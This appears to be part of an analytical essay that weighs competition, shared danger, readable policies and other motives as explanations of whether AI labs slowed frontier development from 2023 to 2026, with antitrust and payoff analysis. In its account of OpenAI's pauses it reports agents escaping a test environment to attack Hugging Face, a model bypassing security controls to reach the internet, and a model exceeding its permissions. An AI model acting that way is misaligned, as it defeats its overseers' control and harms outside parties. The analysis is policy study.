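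Much of this disagreement arises because people use "safety cooperation" to describe different acts. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies that warn each other about an escaped AI agent could make a good case that this reasoning covers them. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Lehane's talks appear to have concerned safety work, not a broader slowdown, so he could be right that they needed no waiver, and Amodei could still be right about pacing.

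In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation, or whether such an agreement needs special protection. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of tests, warnings and joint research, but Felstead's caution is more convincing for a binding limit on speed. Guidance from federal agencies does not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Lawrence's theory might eventually succeed, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to test it.

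The exemptions under discussion in September did not match this need well. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. This is close to what officials already consider lawful. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would solve the legal problem, but it could also protect an ordinary cartel, as critics of the companies' motives fear. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with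 conditions that prevent this abuse.

Permission to agree would not make an agreement hold, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would still gain by breaking an unenforced promise.

### A legal requirement instead

A law that ordered every frontier developer to slow down or stop under defined conditions would deal with both problems. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Companies may also campaign for such a law together, because under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine antitrust law generally does not punish competitors for jointly asking the government to act, even if they would profit from the result.

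A legal penalty can also do more than the bond in the opening section. A company lost that bond only if it raced alone, so mutual racing remained an equilibrium. Suppose a law instead fines a company 2 for racing, whatever its rival does. In the first table, the payoff from racing alone then falls from 4 to 2, and the payoff from mutual racing falls from 1 to −1. Pacing is now better whether or not the rival races, so neither company has to trust the other.

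The fine must reflect the chance of getting caught. Racing brings 1 more than pacing in either column of that table, so the expected fine has to exceed 1. If a regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the fine has to exceed 4, which is everything a company gains by racing alone. The power to block a model's training or release, which appears in two of Amodei's principles, might therefore deter companies better than a fine, but the regulator would still need to know what they are training.

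A legal requirement also solves the coalition problem from the bargaining section, at least among American companies, because the three labs that stayed out in that example would have to take part. The law would not cover Chinese developers, so it could not replace the third step of Amodei's plan.

A statute would not make every agreement lawful. The European carmakers complied with emissions rules but broke competition law by agreeing not to cut emissions further than the rules required. AI companies could run a similar risk if a statute required a 60-day wait and they promised one another never to wait longer. A statute that told companies to negotiate their own speed limit would also create antitrust risk unless it protected the negotiations.

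Felstead wrote in June that nothing suggested Congress was about to act. The prospects improved after the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders support legislation on the dangers of AI, but that the White House may not welcome it, since President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house.

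## What developers did from 2023 to 2026

No American law required frontier developers to slow down between 2023 and the end of 2026, so any company that held back did so without legal compulsion. That makes the period a fair test of the four views, provided we first settle what each one rules out.

### What each view would lead us to expect

If competition explains haste and the race is a prisoner's dilemma played once, no company should hold back to its own disadvantage while its rivals carry on. In Gan's model, which is less strict, a six-week delay would reduce a racing developer's expected payoff by about 4%, and the developer would accept that loss if its own share of the added safety were worth more. Short delays are therefore compatible with a race, and only long or repeated ones would count against this looser version of the explanation.

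If rival companies hold back because they share a danger, they should hold back more as the danger becomes easier to see. A company that slows down should also speed up again when its rivals don't slow down too.

If developers behave like agents that read each other's rules, matching conditional pledges should stay unfulfilled until one company acts first or an outsider sets a date. The other companies should then follow, for the reasons stated in their policies.

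Sceptics expect developers to talk without changing their conduct. If their conduct changes, sceptics expect the cause to be an accident, a legal threat, a share sale or an election rather than a rival's move.

Companies' statements do little to show which of these views is right, because even a company that intends to race gains if its rivals hold back, and so has a reason to call for restraint. Actions are better evidence because they change what a company's staff and computers are doing. The best evidence is actions in which a company gives up sales, time or a competitive position it would otherwise have had.

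### Promises without a price

In 2023, no company adopted the pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter, as all four views predict. The refusal may not be evidence of a race if Amodei is right that the models of the time were too weak to be worth studying.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but neither committed his company to anything. Their answers therefore do not help decide between the views either.

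A month later, Anthropic acted by removing its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. This was unusual because it reduced what the company might have to give up. Competition explains the change most directly, although the theory of readable rules also partly explains it. The change is harder to reconcile with the view that shared danger restrains companies, because Anthropic loosened its commitment while models were becoming more capable. A defender of that view could answer that restraint should weaken when rivals do not follow a company's example, and Anthropic's rivals had not.

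The employees' statement in July was again only words, and the signatories spoke for themselves, not for their companies. It is good evidence that many people inside the companies believe they face a collective action problem, but much weaker evidence about what the companies' leaders would do if the problem went away.

### OpenAI stops after accidents

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that for two weeks the company paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

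A second stop came in September, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an internal model had bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that Astra did not reliably stay within its permissions.

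OpenAI confirmed the training stops and the delayed release on 18 November. Inc. Russia, a business news site, adds that the company had built a system called Control Room, which lets staff watch the computing jobs that its models run and halt them quickly. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* describes an interview in which Greg Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

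OpenAI held back while its rivals carried on, which contradicts the strict version of the competition view. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and 9to5Google reported on 30 September that Google had announced a new model (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*).

It is harder to say which of the other views this supports. OpenAI responded after the danger had become visible, as the shared-danger view predicts. But a company whose agents have just broken out would have reason to stop the same kind of training even if it had no competitors and did not fear a wider catastrophe. In the models of Han and colleagues, a setback harms only the developer that took the risk, and fear of that setback is enough to make the developer careful. This explains OpenAI's pauses at least as well as fear of a common disaster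 does.

One way to separate the two is to look at how other companies responded to OpenAI's accident. If the danger is shared, an accident at one company is evidence about every company's technology. Amodei argued this when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His essay came about two months after the attack, so a rival's accident did at least change what he said. But Anthropic had also reported less severe incidents of its own, so it is hard to attribute the change to OpenAI's accident alone.

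Fear of legal claims explains the timing of the August pause about as well as shared danger does, because the agents had attacked an outside company and a second escape could have brought large claims. Expected regulation is a weaker explanation, since most of the political pressure came later. A stock market listing is weaker still, because OpenAI postponed its own listing in September, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had been trying to reassure buyers of its shares.

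The shelved release is the easiest case to explain without game theory or bargaining theory. Any seller of business software would hesitate to ship a product that exceeds its permissions, because customers would complain or leave. OpenAI also had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by the end of November, so it probably lost some weeks of sales by shelving the release, but not its place at the frontier.

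If published policies work like programs, a pause by a leading developer should have triggered other developers' conditional pledges. But Anthropic released a new model that same month. This did not clearly break its pledge to slow down if others did, because the pledge applied only if several rivals verifiably slowed down, and the pause was by one company recovering from an accident.

### Nine hours in September

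Berkowitz reports that Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. About an hour later, Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m. These competitors had rarely agreed before, and what each of them agreed to helps explain why they did so within a day.

Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. A few days later, in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that pacing means accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, but not stopping. He also disclosed that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that a step is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable.

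Musk meant something else. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would be building a hidden lead rather than pacing in the sense used here, and hidden leads make agreements between rivals hard to keep. Hassabis said that the details still needed working through, and the four men differed on those details.

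The timing also supports the sceptics' view. The midterm elections were less than eight weeks away, and members of Congress were pressing the House Speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also points to a commercial tension, since Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of the documents it needed to sell shares to the public. It is unclear whether this supports the sceptics. A company about to list might want to look responsible, but it would not normally tell investors then that its main product should improve more slowly.

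One promise made that day did involve an act. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) says the evaluators would be teams of outsiders with offices, access badges and company laptops. This is the closest example in the record to what the theory of readable rules would predict, because one company committed first and a rival that could see the commitment copied it within hours.

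A company gives up less by promising to admit evaluators than by slowing down, because it can still develop at full speed. Even so, the companies had trouble keeping the promise. By early December, thezvi judged that they were doing good by letting evaluators in, but were not giving them the full access an employee has. He thinks this is because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control.

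On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord. It was voluntary and set no limit on speed, so it required little of them and we can't infer much from their signatures. Amodei credits it with advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation. According to the column that Ya Libnan reprinted, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement at the start of December, eleven weeks after his first essay.

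### Why the releases prove less than they seem to

Critics could point out that the companies that endorsed pacing kept releasing stronger models. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that made this point in the autumn. Amar Ujala counted twelve models from four companies in about six weeks, a pace that does not look like a slowdown.

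But a model released to customers in late September was mostly, if not entirely, shaped by decisions made before the 12th. If a company chose to slow down that day, the change would appear first in the training runs it started afterwards, and customers would notice only months later. Autumn release dates are therefore better evidence of how fast the companies were moving in the summer than of whether they slowed down after the 12th.

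Direct evidence of development speed is better than a count of releases. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. This is awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had called for a slowdown, although the comparison includes many months before he did so.

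Amodei's explanation for the acceleration makes the figure harder to interpret. He says that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If so, a company speeds up even without extra effort, and would have to restrain itself just to stay at last year's speed. Suppose a company is working twice as fast as before and then stops completely for six weeks. Over a year it would still do almost 1.8 times as much work as before. By the definition used here, it would have paced only if safety work had sped up to match.

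This leaves the releases compatible with every view.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay was not forced by an accident. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment (how well it does what its developers intend).

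Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push the frontier to areas such as alignment and began its 14-day wait between generations, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company kept selling its current models and said it could delay further if its safety and security work was not good enough.

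Amodei calls the six-week sacrifice very substantial. It would be nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers. In September, though, he had written that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is at most 12% of that extra time.

The delay was thus long compared with the gap between rivals but short compared with what Amodei thinks the danger calls for. Competition would produce this combination, because a company that delays alone loses ground to its rivals every week and so has reason to keep the delay short. In September, Amodei argued that a shared speed limit between countries would give up relatively little strategic advantage, because everyone would slow down together.

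A commenter on the LessWrong post by StanislavKrym gives another reason for delaying only briefly. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it leads a fast race, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. By its own estimate, dropping out would then make the world less safe, even if it lost no money. The numbers are the commenter's illustration, but the argument would explain why a company asks everyone to slow down and still refuses to stop alone. Such a policy depends heavily on the company trusting itself more than its rivals, and every company may do that.

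The explanations that have nothing to do with rivals are stronger here than Amodei's account suggests, and they differ in how well they fit:

| Possible cause of the delay | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | Staff reportedly doubted that new internal models could be released safely, and unreleased models had found an attack on new encryption standards | Amodei says that no incident, and no credible concern about one, led to it |
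| Legal exposure | Stolen weights or a misaligned model could bring claims | A model that does not yet exist has harmed nobody |
| The stock market listing | Anthropic disclosed the delay two weeks after its shares began trading | New shareholders would normally want the next model sooner |
| Expected regulation | Democratic victories had made a law more likely, and Anthropic was proposing one | A company can support a bill without delaying its own work |

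Expected regulation is the best supported of the four explanations. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the midterm results and public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Amodei presented the delay and the 14-day wait as first steps towards following the rules he wanted Congress to pass. A company that expects such rules gives up less by adopting them early, and has more credibility when it helps to write them.

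The listing explains the date of the announcement better than it explains the delay. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day, but they were recovering from a slide the week before, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed a slower schedule.

Amodei said that no incident was involved, but Inc. Russia, relaying an Axios account based on more than two dozen sources, reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic thought capabilities were growing faster than the means of controlling them. Some wanted to stop training stronger systems. People inside a company can see danger without an accident, and a delay made in response to their warnings would fit the shared-danger view well. It would also fit the sceptics' point that a company's staff and investors can want different things.

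Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic sacrificed anything, since it might have just finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. A third commenter replies that an insider would expose such a public deception. The transfer of more than 100 employees is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, and a company that slowed down only to save money would have cut the work instead of reassigning people to safety work.

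Readers of Anthropic's written policy would not have predicted the delay, which came in roughly the situation where the policy makes no specific commitment. Amodei did not say he was responding to OpenAI's pauses, but that is weak evidence that he wasn't, because the lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down gives every company a reason to describe restraint as its own decision.

### The events against the predictions

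In the table, "strict competition" means the prediction that no company accepts a cost alone, and "other motives" means the causes that sceptics emphasise.

| Event | Kind of evidence | Views it fits | Views it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: no company follows the open letter | Inaction | All four equally | None |
| January 2026: Hassabis and Amodei favour a joint pause | Words | All four equally | None |
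| February: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Act that removes a cost | Competition best | Shared danger, weakly |
| July: employees' statement | Words | All four equally | None |
| August and September: OpenAI pauses training | Costly act | Shared danger and other motives equally | Strict competition |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Costly act | Other motives best, then shared danger | Strict competition |
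| 12 September: four companies endorse pacing | Words | All four equally | None |
| 12 September: OpenAI copies Anthropic's promise on evaluators | Act with a small cost | Readable rules best | The claim that talk changes nothing |
| September to November: releases continue | Acts, but restraint unknown | All four equally | None |
| 29 September: White House accord | Words | All four equally | None |
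| 30 November: Anthropic discloses its delay | Costly act of disputed size | Shared danger, looser competition and other motives equally | Strict competition, and readable rules weakly |

Six of the eleven events fit every view equally well, and four of those six were only statements. The acts that required developers to give something up all date from the second half of 2026, when the danger was easier to see and regulation was more likely. Those two changes happened at the same time, which is the main reason their effects can't be separated using this record.

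VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading on the same day for strict limits. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether anyone else will slow down. Despite the pleas, no rival was publicly known to have matched Anthropic's delay by 3 December, though coordination could improve in the following months.

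If Anthropic starts training in January as planned, that would be consistent with every view. Another delay while its rivals release stronger models would count against both versions of the competition view and against the idea that restraint fades when nobody reciprocates. An early start after a rival's breakthrough would support those views. The most informative result would be a rival delaying its own training without having had an accident, followed by a longer delay at Anthropic, because internal problems at either company would not easily explain that sequence.
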